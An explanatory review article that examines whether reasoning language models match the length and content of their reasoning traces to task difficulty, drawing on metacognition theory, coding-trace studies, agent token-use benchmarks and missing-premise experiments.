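# How Reasoning Models Vary Their Deliberation with Task Difficulty

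## What would it mean for a model to match its thinking to a task?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it gives a final answer. Like an ordinary language model, it responds to a prompt one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but the first part of its output is a reasoning trace, which may run from a few lines to many pages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that established the type. Researchers measure a trace's length in tokens and often call the process of writing it "thinking" or "deliberation". Both terms describe observable output and don't imply anything about what happens inside the network.

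Reasoning models write more on some tasks than on others, and they do different things in the traces. These differences may show that deliberation varies with difficulty, but they do not establish that the model judges difficulty and acts on that judgement, because the variation could occur without it.

### Traces and the training that produces them

A trace reads like scratch paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes part of one in which the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree polynomial. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) observes that words like "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders what it has written.

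Nobody wrote those reconsiderations for R1-Zero to copy. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training that rewards a model when a checker finds its final answer correct. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against test cases. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its working between the required tags. The training algorithm then scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

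$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", sets how strongly training makes such an attempt more likely, or less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the tags properly, each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A correct attempt gets the same advantage whether it is 300 or 9,000 tokens long. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training of this kind, in general terms, as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer.

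So the length of the trace can vary, up to a cap (32,768 tokens for most of R1-Zero's training, 65,536 later). If longer working makes a correct answer more likely on some type of problem, long attempts score above the mean more often there, and training reinforces them, even though the reward has no term for length. When all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, every reward equals the mean, so training on that problem does nothing to shorten a rambling trace. A rough fit between length and difficulty could therefore emerge from training even if the model contains no estimate of difficulty, and so could plenty of waste on easy problems.

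Reasoning can vary in content as well as length. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the question of how models adapt their reasoning to different coding tasks. They sorted the content of traces into 15 reasoning actions, each an identifiable kind of step. Planning control flow means working out the order of operations and the branches of a program. Writing a test means picking an input and stating what the code should return for it, for instance that "192.168.0.1" should count as a valid internet address. Checking an edge case means considering what happens in a situation such as an empty list. The scheme also distinguishes comparing two approaches before writing code from reconsidering the approach afterwards.

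The length of a reasoning trace and the actions a model takes in it can vary independently. Of two 800-token traces, one might consist mostly of testing and the other of choosing between software libraries. A model might also follow the same routine on every task and just write more at each step when the task is bigger. Evidence that a model adapts how much it writes is therefore not evidence that it adapts what it does, or vice versa.

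### Whose difficulty?

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that difficulty depends on who attempts the task and on what counts as success. The word "difficulty" can refer to at least three quantities.

Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem, which researchers measure by error rates, ratings or response times. Lugoloobi and colleagues take their difficulty scores from item response theory, a statistical method that uses the results of many test-takers to place each question on a scale from 0 to 1.

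Model difficulty is how often a given model fails a problem under given settings. Its mirror image is the expected success rate:

$$s(\pi, q) = \Pr(\text{an answer drawn from } \pi \text{ on question } q \text{ is correct})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model together with its settings, and one estimates $s$ by running the model many times on the same question and counting successes. The definition includes the settings because different problems may be hard for the same network when it is allowed to reason for longer. Difficulty also depends on how success is defined. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will usually fail on a single try, but if it gets five independent tries and only one has to be right, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

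Structural complexity is a property of the problem itself, such as the number of steps its solution needs. We can count these steps without testing a solver, but the number depends on the solution method.

Two small problems show how far measures of difficulty can disagree. The first is to add up twenty three-digit numbers. The second is a well-known trick question that asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The sum is far more complex structurally, since it takes nearly sixty single-digit additions even before the carrying, while the puzzle takes a subtraction and a halving. Yet most people get the puzzle wrong, while a patient adult with a pencil will usually get the sum right. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) describes the puzzle as simple to compute but hard to answer because a misleading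 reply, ten cents, comes to mind before the correct answer, five cents. The puzzle is therefore harder for people by error rate, even though the sum takes them longer. A language model may have seen the puzzle so often in its training text that it can recite the answer, and still drop a carry somewhere in the sum. For that model, the sum would be the harder problem by error rate, the opposite of the result for people.

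Suppose such a model writes 900 tokens on the sum and 60 on the puzzle. The sum is structurally more complex, takes people longer and is the problem the model fails more often, but people get the puzzle wrong more often. Whether the model "thought harder about the harder problem" therefore depends on which measure of difficulty is used.

### Meeting difficulty and deciding what to do about it

Even with the measure fixed, effort can match difficulty in more than one way. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates difficulty registration from deliberation allocation. Registration is the tendency of effort to rise from easier problems to harder ones. Allocation is how a solver distributes further effort after meeting difficulty, including when it stops. For example, two students might both spend longest on the last question of an exam, but when they make no progress,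 one goes back to check earlier answers while the other keeps trying variations of the same failed approach. If their times rank the questions in the same order, they register difficulty alike but allocate their effort differently.

Both terms describe behaviour, but an older vocabulary from psychology is more useful for describing what produces it. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta-level, which represents how the task is going. When a student prepares for an examination, the memorising happens at the object level, and the student's sense of how well the material has sunk in belongs to the meta-level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries instructions down to start, continue or end an activity. Nelson and Narens compared control to speaking into a telephone handset and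 monitoring to listening. The two are logically independent, and control needs monitoring beside it because speaking gives you no information about the other end of the line.

Monitoring and control are independent, so a system can have one without the other. Nelson and Narens sketched a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A reasoning model would fit this description if its internal state distinguished the problems it was about to fail, but it wrote the same amount on all of them. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) describes the converse, a blanket policy, in which a system regulates its behaviour without telling its good answers from its bad ones. A reasoning model that checked every answer twice, whatever the question, would be following such a policy.

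Engineers can also supply the missing control through software outside the model, while the model does the monitoring. The system in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) prompts a model to report its confidence before it starts and after each attempt, then uses a separate rule to determine whether to stop, try again or combine the answers so far. A reasoning model working by itself has no separate controller. The same network generates both the reasoning and the token that ends it, so any meta-level would have to be learned.

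Wang notes that registration is broader than monitoring, because it can be observed in a model's behaviour without any report of confidence. A model that wrote one line for every addition in a sum would register the difficulty of long sums very well without monitoring anything.

### Five tests of a judgement about difficulty

The distinctions above, and the ways human judgements go wrong, suggest five further requirements for saying that a model judges difficulty and acts on that judgement.

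1. The judgement tracks difficulty for this model, and not just surface cues. Long questions, rare words and labels such as "olympiad" all go with harder problems on average, and a model could respond to those alone. People do something similar. They judge the anagram HIWEN easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, Ackerman and Thompson report, when in fact pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve. Any supposed estimate of difficulty therefore has to beat predictions from simple features; Lugoloobi and colleagues use the length of the question and the frequency of its words as baselines. It also has to predict this model's failures. A model may have absorbed from its training text a good idea of what people find hard, which is knowledge of a kind, but about somebody else.

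2. It exists before the work is done. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, borrow William James's old question: do we run from the bear because we are frightened, or are we frightened because we run? Learners may spend longer on an item because they judge it hard. They may also just work until the item gives way and conclude from the time it took that it must have been hard. A model that called a problem difficult at the end of a 10,000-token trace might be doing no more than reading its own odometer. The clearest evidence would be an estimate that is present once the model has read the question and before it writes anything. A later estimate can count too, since working and judging may alternate, but only towards the effort that comes after it.

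3. It causes the allocation. An estimate that merely accompanies long traces could be the time traveller's kind of knowledge, accurate and idle. To find out, one has to change the estimate while leaving the question alone and see whether the length or content of the trace changes with it. A separate causal question is whether the extra effort does any good, and for that Wang proposes assigning different token budgets at random to runs of the same model on the same problem. An experiment of that sort would show what longer reasoning buys. It would not show why the model chose to reason for longer in the first place.

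4. It holds on unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on thousands of competition problems could learn that questions about three tangent circles go with long traces, much as a commuter learns which days the bus is late. That habit would look like judgement for as long as the questions stayed familiar. Familiarity misleads people as well: Ackerman and Thompson report that familiar content can make people worse at logical problems while leaving them more confident. The estimate should therefore still work on types of task that resemble nothing in training, or at least degrade gently.

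5. It responds to stakes and budget. How much effort a problem deserves depends on what a right answer is worth and what else the effort could buy, a calculation that theorists call the value of further computation. Nelson and Narens accordingly let the expected reward influence when a person gives up searching memory for an answer. Koriat and colleagues contrast data-driven effort, where an item takes whatever time it calls for, with goal-driven effort, where the learner invests time for a purpose. A student may linger over a chapter because it is difficult, because it will be on the examination, or both. Short of time, learners turn to the easier items. A model with the same flexibility might spend less on its hardest problems when tokens are scarce, and the usual link between length and difficulty would then weaken or reverse because the judgement was working.

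Variation in length alone passes none of these tests. A sorting program takes longer on a longer list, and its running time closely follows structural complexity, but nothing in it estimates how hard the job will be. A model's traces could likewise grow longer on harder problems because the work has more steps, or because long questions trigger long answers. We can't tell from the length of a finished trace whether the model first estimated the difficulty, or whether that estimate drove the writing. On familiar problems with fixed stakes, length also provides no evidence about the last two requirements. But a model that did estimate difficulty could produce exactly the same curve of length against difficulty, so the curve isn't evidence against a judgement either.

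## Do models reason differently about self-contained and dependent code?

We have to read a model's traces to tell whether it changes what it does from task to task, and not only how much it writes. In September 2025, Halim and colleagues had five openly available reasoning models each write 230 Python functions, some self-contained and others dependent on code elsewhere. Two programmers labelled the steps in all 1,150 traces, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning is "context-sensitive". Some differences between tasks do look large, especially in how often models test their own code. But the study's method can't really establish the finer differences, and the model seems to matter at least as much as the task.

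### How far a function has to reach

The functions come from the benchmark *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its creators pointed out that earlier benchmarks mostly contained functions that need nothing beyond Python and its standard library, while more than 70% of the functions in popular open-source projects need more than that. So they took real functions from 43 Python projects and sorted them by how far the code each one uses is from the function itself.

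| Level | What the function needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Python's built-in functions, such as `min()` | 35 |
| Standard library | Modules that come with Python, such as `os` | 28 |
| Third-party library | Packages that a programmer has to install, such as `requests` | 21 |
| Class-dependent | Other code in the same class | 55 |
| File-dependent | Code elsewhere in the same file | 68 |
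| Project-dependent | Code in the project's other files | 23 |

A function that converts a file size such as "500K" into a number of bytes needs only built-in operations, and its description tells a programmer everything needed to write it. A function at the far end of the scale might have the description "Save the record in the project's standard format". Another file defines that format, so a programmer would have to read that file or guess well to write the function correctly.

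The models in Halim and colleagues' study had to guess. Their prompt contained only the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a short description, with none of the surrounding code. Greater dependency therefore also meant more missing information, and a comparison between levels can't separate the two. (Adding some of that context to the prompt helped four of the five models slightly.)

Dependency also doesn't measure structural complexity. Yu and colleagues describe CoderEval's standalone functions as simple, practical jobs, such as converting an integer to a string. The functions in HumanEval, an older benchmark, also need no outside code but tend to be more algorithmic. A method that calls three helper functions can be trivial for someone who has the file open.

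The levels do roughly track how hard the tasks are for models. The next table gives Pass@1, the percentage of tasks that a model solves with a single answer. For the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, the left number is with reasoning and the right number is without.

| Level | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 28.6 | 40.0 / 42.9 | 51.4 / 48.6 | 51.4 / 48.6 | 54.3 |
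| Standard library | 25.0 | 39.3 / 35.7 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Third-party library | 19.0 | 19.0 / 23.8 | 28.6 / 28.6 | 28.6 / 28.6 | 38.1 |
| Class-dependent | 10.9 | 12.7 / 14.5 | 23.6 / 14.5 | 23.6 / 21.8 | 18.5 |
| File-dependent | 10.3 | 17.6 / 23.5 | 25.0 / 23.5 | 25.0 / 26.5 | 19.1 |
| Project-dependent | 4.3 | 4.3 / 13.0 | 4.3 / 8.7 | 13.0 / 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All tasks | 15.2 | 21.3 / 24.8 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 30.9 / 30.0 | 27.8 |

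With reasoning on, the five models average 45% on self-contained functions and 6% on project-dependent ones, where they managed seven correct answers in 115 attempts. File-dependent functions were no harder than class-dependent ones. (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B have identical scores at five of the six levels with reasoning on, which may be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

Turning reasoning on made surprisingly little difference. It lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's overall score by 3.5 points and raised the other two models' scores by 2.2 and 0.9 points, and there was no level at which all three improved. However these models adapt their reasoning to the task, doing so didn't improve their scores much here.

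### What the annotators counted

The two annotators developed their scheme on 725 traces, then independently labelled the other 425 to measure their agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The final scheme groups the 15 reasoning actions into four phases.

| Phase | Reasoning actions |
|---|---|
| Requirements gathering | Identifying the task; understanding the context; identifying constraints |
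| Solution planning | Recalling knowledge; planning control flow; comparing solutions; recognising ambiguity |
| Implementation | Writing partial "scaffold" code; writing complete code |
| Reflection | Writing a unit test; exploring alternatives afterwards; checking edge cases; finding flaws; checking style; asserting that the code is right |

The analysis is based only on whether an action occurs in a trace, so one sentence about an empty list counts the same as two pages of edge cases. Halim and colleagues don't compare trace lengths across levels, so their results are informative about which steps models take but hardly at all about how much effort they put into each.

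The clearest difference is in unit tests, which appear in 40% of traces for self-contained functions and 32% for standard-library functions, but in fewer than 11% at higher levels of dependency. Models are therefore least likely to test the kinds of code they fail on most, whereas a careful programmer who sensed trouble would presumably test more. This is probably because a test needs an expected output, and a model can't work one out for an object whose definition it has never seen.

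These tests are also weaker than actual tests, because the model reasons through them without running the code. Qwen3-14B tried three inputs on its file-size function, got the expected answer for 1.5 gigabytes wrong, and marked all three tests as correct.

Ambiguity recognition, by contrast, seems to become more common as dependency increases. This step means noticing that the prompt leaves something out, such as whether an argument called "commands" holds one command or several. It appears in 82% of class-dependent traces and 83% of file-dependent ones. Halim and colleagues write that models usually do without it at the simpler levels. They report no rate for those levels, but their other figures imply a minimum. The step appears in more than 80% of the Qwen3 and QwQ traces and at least 15% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's, or at least 67% overall. Even if every project-dependent trace contained it,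 about 35% of the traces at the three simplest levels would have to contain it too. So the models look for ambiguity quite often when there is little to find, and the rise with dependency is probably real but smaller than "usually do without" suggests.

It doesn't always help, either. In one trace where the input types were unclear, Qwen3-1.7B got stuck repeating the same clarifications and assumptions.

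### What successful traces have in common

Halim and colleagues also report more specific adjustments. With third-party libraries, models recall how the libraries work and explore alternatives. With class-dependent code, they favour compatibility with the existing class and give little attention to edge cases. With file-dependent code, they write out complete solutions and check edge cases more. If this pattern held up, it would show that models adapt their reasoning to the task in impressive detail.

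The contrasts come from association-rule mining, which retailers use to find products that sell together. Here it is used to find combinations of reasoning actions that go with correct code. Suppose that 45 of 100 traces lead to correct code, and that 30 of the 100 contain a unit test, 18 of which lead to correct code. The rule "unit test, therefore correct" has a support of 18%, the share of all traces that contain a test and lead to correct code. Its confidence is 60%, the share of traces with a test that lead to correct code, which is well above the 45% for all traces. If "identifying the task" occurs in all 100 traces, the support and confidence of the rule "identifies the task, therefore correct" are both 45%. This rule has more support than the one about tests, but it doesn't help predict which traces lead to correct code, because its confidence is the same as the overall rate.

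Much of the evidence about class-dependent code has this defect. The top ten combinations at that level use only six actions: identifying the task, understanding the context, identifying constraints, recalling knowledge, planning control flow and asserting that the code is right. Halim and colleagues list the five most common patterns for each model, and all 25 contain all six actions. Confidence also falls from above 0.5 at the simpler levels to roughly 0.2 or 0.3 at the class and file levels, where the average pass rates are already 18% and 19%.

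The models may check edge cases in most class-dependent traces even though edge cases are missing from the class-level top ten. More than 80% of all Qwen3 and QwQ traces contain an edge-case check, and the check could still be left out of the top ten if class-dependent traces with it passed no more often than those without it. The contrast with file-dependent code is also weak, since the four highest-ranked file-level combinations are all on the class-level list.

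Nearly every combination on the third-party list includes a unit test. If the 11% ceiling on tests covers third-party tasks, as the wording suggests, those combinations occur in at most 11 of the 105 traces. At the project level, seven passes were too few to yield any combinations.

A more basic limitation is that mining for success describes only the traces that worked. About four in five traces for class- and file-dependent functions failed, so this approach leaves out most of the evidence about how models respond to such tasks.

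The evidence from whole traces is also weaker than it looks. Halim and colleagues report that the five most common patterns, all of them long, appear most often at the class, file and project levels. But those levels hold 146 of the 230 tasks, so raw counts would be highest there even if models reasoned the same way about every task. They also describe the fifth pattern as a short one for straightforward tasks, in which the model goes directly from planning to the answer, yet their table lists that pattern with scaffold code, complete code and four kinds of reflection. The description seems to fit DeepSeek-R1-7B's most common pattern better, since that one has no implementation phase. The paper also says in one passage that only 10% of traces omit implementation and in another that just 30% to 55% include it, which can't both be right.

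### Does self-testing help, or just go with easier tasks?

To link single actions with correctness, Halim and colleagues used the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together:

$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of traces that contain the action and pass, $b$ the number that contain it and fail, $c$ the number that lack it and pass, and $d$ the number that lack it and fail. Suppose 40 traces contain a test and half of them pass, while 160 contain none and a quarter of them pass. Then $a$ = 20, $b$ = 20, $c$ = 40 and $d$ = 120, and φ is about 0.22. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the traces with a test were exactly the ones that passed, and a coefficient of 0 would mean that tests and passing were unrelated.

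Writing unit tests had the strongest link with correct code, but even that link was weak. Identifying constraints, recognising ambiguity and comparing solutions had weak negative links with correct code. Halim and colleagues suggest that writing tests helps models validate their logic, and that the other three often appear when a prompt is unclear and lead to bad assumptions.

But the coefficients pool all the levels, and easy tasks have both more tests and more passes. Even if writing a test made no difference, pooling would produce a positive correlation. With tests in 40% of self-contained traces, 32% of standard-library traces and 10% of the rest, and every level passing at its actual average rate, traces with a test would pass 33% of the time and the others 23%, giving a φ of about 0.08. Some of the apparent benefit of testing therefore comes from the mix of tasks. Pooling also lowers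 the coefficient for ambiguity recognition, which is common at levels where most code fails anyway. Comparing traces with and without a test on the same function would be much more informative.

### The model matters as much as the task

Comparing solutions, recognising ambiguity, checking edge cases and exploring alternatives each occur in more than 80% of the Qwen3 and QwQ traces, but in only 15% to 46% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's. This gap is as large as any that Halim and colleagues report between levels, even though the models were given the same tasks and prompts. The most common patterns are nearly the same across the three Qwen3 models, although the largest is eight times the size of the smallest. Halim and colleagues attribute the gap to training data.

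A model seems to follow much the same routine for every task, with small adjustments. The best-supported adjustments are that it writes fewer tests and remarks on ambiguity more often when the prompt omits code that the function needs. It is fair to call this "context-sensitive", but the term would also describe a model that wrote a test whenever it could work out an expected output and never considered how difficult the task was.

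### From functions to bugs in real projects

Later work has compared tasks that differ more sharply. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models write functions from a specification and repair bugs in real Python projects. They labelled each of 3,943 segments from 104 traces by its main activity.

| Activity | Writing functions | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|
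| Forming a strategy | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Verification | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Diagnosing and locating the fault | 0% | 46.1% |

Models again check their work less on the task they fail most often, which here is bug repair. No model repaired more than 8% of the bugs, while all four solved about 76% or 77% of the problems in HumanEval Pro, one of the two function-writing benchmarks. The repair prompt included the faulty code and usually the failing test, so missing context does not fully explain the drop in checking this time. Huang and colleagues suggest that models used the test to help find the fault, and so had less reason to bring it up again to check the repair.

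The labels are rougher than Halim and colleagues' (kappa was 0.57), and the sample excludes traces longer than 3,000 tokens. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four models, this limit excludes more than half of the traces on both HumanEval Pro and the bugs. Even so, a gap between 34% and 5% is hard to attribute to noisy labelling.

Qwen3-32B reasoned very differently on HumanEval Pro and on the bugs, but at about the same length. It wrote a median of 3,318 tokens on HumanEval Pro, where it solved 76.5% of the problems, and 3,469 on the bugs, where it solved 7.9%. It wrote only 2,221 on MBPP Pro, the other function-writing benchmark, which was slightly harder for it than HumanEval Pro.

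Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, show how distinctive those activities are. They used language models to label the actions in 3,376 traces, with eight kinds of action across four jobs: writing code, predicting a program's output, debugging, and translating between programming languages. A simple classifier then predicted the job from the actions alone. It was right about 86% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 25% for guessing. When trained only on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, it still reached 83% to 85% on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1.

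This is good evidence that models do different things on different kinds of task, and that these differences carry over from one model to another. It is weaker evidence of judgement, because the tasks themselves require different steps. Predicting a program's output involves tracing variables and translating a program involves writing one, so any competent solver's work would look different on the two tasks. Yin and colleagues treat the patterns as regularities in the text, not as direct evidence of what happens inside the model.

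They also had language models judge whether each trace was coherent, with people settling the uncertain cases. When writing code, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 17,163 tokens in the incoherent traces and 7,102 in the coherent ones. Across all four tasks, the incoherent traces contained relatively more redesign, reflection and recall of facts, and relatively less checking and coding. Harder problems may produce more incoherent traces, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the extra length and redesign caused the incoherence or resulted from it.

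Human readers noticed a similar weakness. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, asked 21 people to rate the reasoning of six models on 100 practical programming tasks, most of which use software libraries. The most common flaw was failing to handle edge cases, and reasoning was more often incomplete on hard tasks. However, only 14 of the tasks were hard. The researchers also told the models to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, which may have made it tidier than a natural trace.

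### Libraries or hard problems?

In CoderEval, using outside code is correlated with failure. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, offer a way to separate the two. They gave seven fairly small reasoning models a limit of 32,000 tokens and counted how often a model was still reasoning when it ran out. This was generally rare on short, simple functions and common on programming-contest problems, which are hard but need little outside code. Models generally ran out much less often on BigCodeBench, the library-heavy benchmark from which Xue and colleagues drew their tasks, than on the contest problems. Twist and colleagues conclude that problem difficulty may drive very long traces more than library use does.

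Long answers weren't the cause either. Several models often ran out of tokens when they had to find an input that would make a short function return a given value, even though the answer may be a single number. Most of them rarely ran out when they had to predict the output from a given input. Predicting the output only requires following the code, whereas finding an input can require searching through possibilities.

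Of the traces that hit the limit, 94% contained a loop, with the same passage repeating at least three times, so not all those tokens should be counted as deliberation. Some of the looping may be an artefact of the setup. Twist and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, and when Halim and colleagues tried that setting, they got timeouts and incoherent repetition.

### Agents that can open the files

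The models discussed so far answered in one go. Coding agents, which can search a project, open files and run programs, are closer to how programmers now use AI. An agent that needs a function from another file can read it, and this work becomes part of its effort.

Studies of agents often use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with estimates of how long a developer would need to fix each one. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a system that uses a Qwen3 reasoning model to find the code responsible for an issue. The system used an average of 21,300 tokens on the easiest issues, 32,800 on medium ones and 35,100 on the hardest. The correlation between token use and human-rated difficulty was only 0.28, and some issues rated easy took more than 80,000 tokens.

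In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a similarly modest result with eight larger models. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between human-rated difficulty and total tokens was 0.32, and 11% of the issues rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes. Most of these tokens are input, because the agent's whole history goes back into the model at every round, so the totals reflect reading and rereading far more than deliberation. Again, some models consistently used more tokens than others. Those that used the most on issues that every model solved also used the most on issues that none solved. Bai and colleagues think that agents lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

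Developers advertise models that better match their effort to the task. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* reports that the 2025 model used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on light requests and could spend twice as long on others. But OpenAI identified the light requests by how few tokens the responses used, not by an independent measure of difficulty. The figure therefore shows that the model's effort varied more widely than GPT-5's, but not whether it varied with difficulty.

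In all of these comparisons, the tasks differ in many ways at once. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, avoided this by generating 6,840 tasks and changing one feature at a time. In one kind of task, a function gained a new input, which the agent had to pass down through all the functions that depended on it. The agent had to edit between 5 and 200 functions. Other versions varied how much irrelevant code surrounded the target, how many steps a calculation took, or how many extra instructions the agent had to follow. They tested six agents, which ran on models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

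As tasks grew, agents spent more tokens on reading and analysing code in three of the four versions. They spent more on editing only when they had more instructions to follow. Nothing else about the tasks changed systematically, so task size must have caused the shift. We can't draw such a firm conclusion from the labelled traces. Still, the agents needn't have judged the larger tasks to be harder, since a bigger program contains more to read.

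The exception was the version with longer calculations, where reading and analysis didn't grow and agents could often just run the code and look at the result. They took similar shortcuts elsewhere, such as writing a small script to make all the edits at once, so with the right tool a much larger task was not necessarily harder. Their accuracy stayed nearly perfect on everything except the longest lists of instructions.

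Balepur and colleagues wanted a task that did get harder, so they gave agents two classes that did almost the same thing in different-looking code and asked them to move the shared logic into a third. When the classes were longer, the agents read and analyzed far more, made only small edits, and were less accurate. Over 90% of the solutions still behaved correctly. The agents usually erred by leaving too much code in place because they hadn't found the individual lines that really differed. On this task, their extra effort went mostly to the right activity but didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

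## Is it difficulty or missing information that changes the reasoning?

In Halim and colleagues' study, harder tasks were also missing more information, so either factor could explain why models mentioned ambiguity more often and wrote fewer tests for dependent functions. On that benchmark, a model that wrote more whenever a fact was missing would seem to be responding to difficulty.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a prompt can leave a model guessing. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, as with the unclear "commands" argument. An underspecified request has one reading but omits something needed to carry it out, such as a project's format for saving records. Underspecification is harder to detect because nothing in the request marks the gap, and a model can assume a value without mentioning it. A model's remarks about ambiguity therefore only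 partly show how much it had to guess.

### Putting the missing code back

The obvious test is to supply the missing code and see what changes. Halim and colleagues ran part of this test by giving the same five models the same 230 functions with a longer prompt, which also listed imported packages and the function's dependencies within its file and class. The table gives Pass@1 in percent with the original prompt and then with the added context.

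| Model | All tasks | Class-, file- and project-dependent | Other three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 15.2 → 16.5 | 9.6 → 9.6 | 25.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3 → 23.0 | 13.7 → 17.8 | 34.5 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 → 30.4 | 21.2 → 24.7 | 45.2 → 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 → 30.0 | 22.6 → 22.6 | 45.2 → 42.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 27.8 → 30.4 | 16.4 → 20.5 | 47.6 → 47.6 |

With the added context, success across all five models rose from 16.7% to 19.0% at the three dependent levels and fell from 39.5% to 38.3% at the other levels, where the original prompt left out less. This would be expected if missing information were holding the models back, but the gain at the dependent levels was 17 correct answers in 730 attempts, which could easily be luck. Halim and colleagues also tried a prompt that added no information and just told the models to write tests before the code. Each prompt raised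 the total number of solved tasks from 287 to 300 out of 1,150, so the added context helped no more than the instruction to write tests first.

The gap may still have mattered, because the added context was limited. The prompt template has no slot for code in the project's other files, which project-dependent functions need. If the remaining slots held only names, the prompt would have shown that a helper function exists but not what it does.

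The bigger problem is that Halim and colleagues report whether the new prompt improved the answers, but not whether it changed the reasoning. If the remarks on ambiguity had disappeared once the context was added, we would know that its absence had caused them, even if the code was no better.

The traces from the original prompt do contain plenty of reasoning about missing information. While planning a function that updates a list, Qwen3-14B brought up a similarly named function, guessed that it "probably takes a dict", and based its plan on that guess. In the trace where Qwen3-1.7B got stuck on unclear types, the extra text was clearly caused by the prompt leaving out a definition, which more reasoning couldn't have supplied.

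### Questions with a premise removed

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because one can delete a single fact from a complete problem. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, did this to 582 school word problems and 58 competition problems. Take a problem about someone who runs three sprints three times a week. Without the length of a sprint, there is no way to work out the weekly distance. In their definition, the full set of premises $P$ gives the question $Q$ exactly one answer, and removing the premise $P_i$ leaves it with none or with several:

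$$|\mathcal{F}(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\}, Q)| \neq 1$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of answers that follow from the premises. The deletion shortens the problem and adds no steps to its solution, so greater structural complexity can't explain a longer trace. The next table gives the average response length in tokens.

| Model | School, complete | School, premise missing | Competition, complete | Competition, premise missing |
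|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 3,200 | 7,268 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 1,553 | 3,772 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2,502 | 4,189 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 472 | 487 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini wrote about as much on a school problem with a premise missing as on a complete competition problem, so length alone couldn't distinguish the two cases. GPT-4o's responses hardly changed in length when a premise was missing.

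Missing information also changed the content of the responses. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to the school problems, the words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" went from about 4 per response to 45, and "alternatively" from about 2 to 17. Annotators using Halim and colleagues' scheme would probably have labelled much of this text as recognising ambiguity or comparing solutions. Missing information alone might therefore produce some of the differences in reasoning actions that appeared in the code study.

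A model given an incomplete problem should point out what is missing. DeepSeek-R1 did so for only 16.5% of the incomplete school problems and o1 for 55.7%. Yet when Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check DeepSeek-R1's traces step by step, 95.5% of them contained a doubt about whether the problem could be solved. The first doubt came at step two on average, in responses of about 54 steps. This looks like monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms. However, a passing doubt is not a conclusion that the problem can't be solved, and the 95.5% figure would be more informative alongside the rate of such doubts on complete problems.

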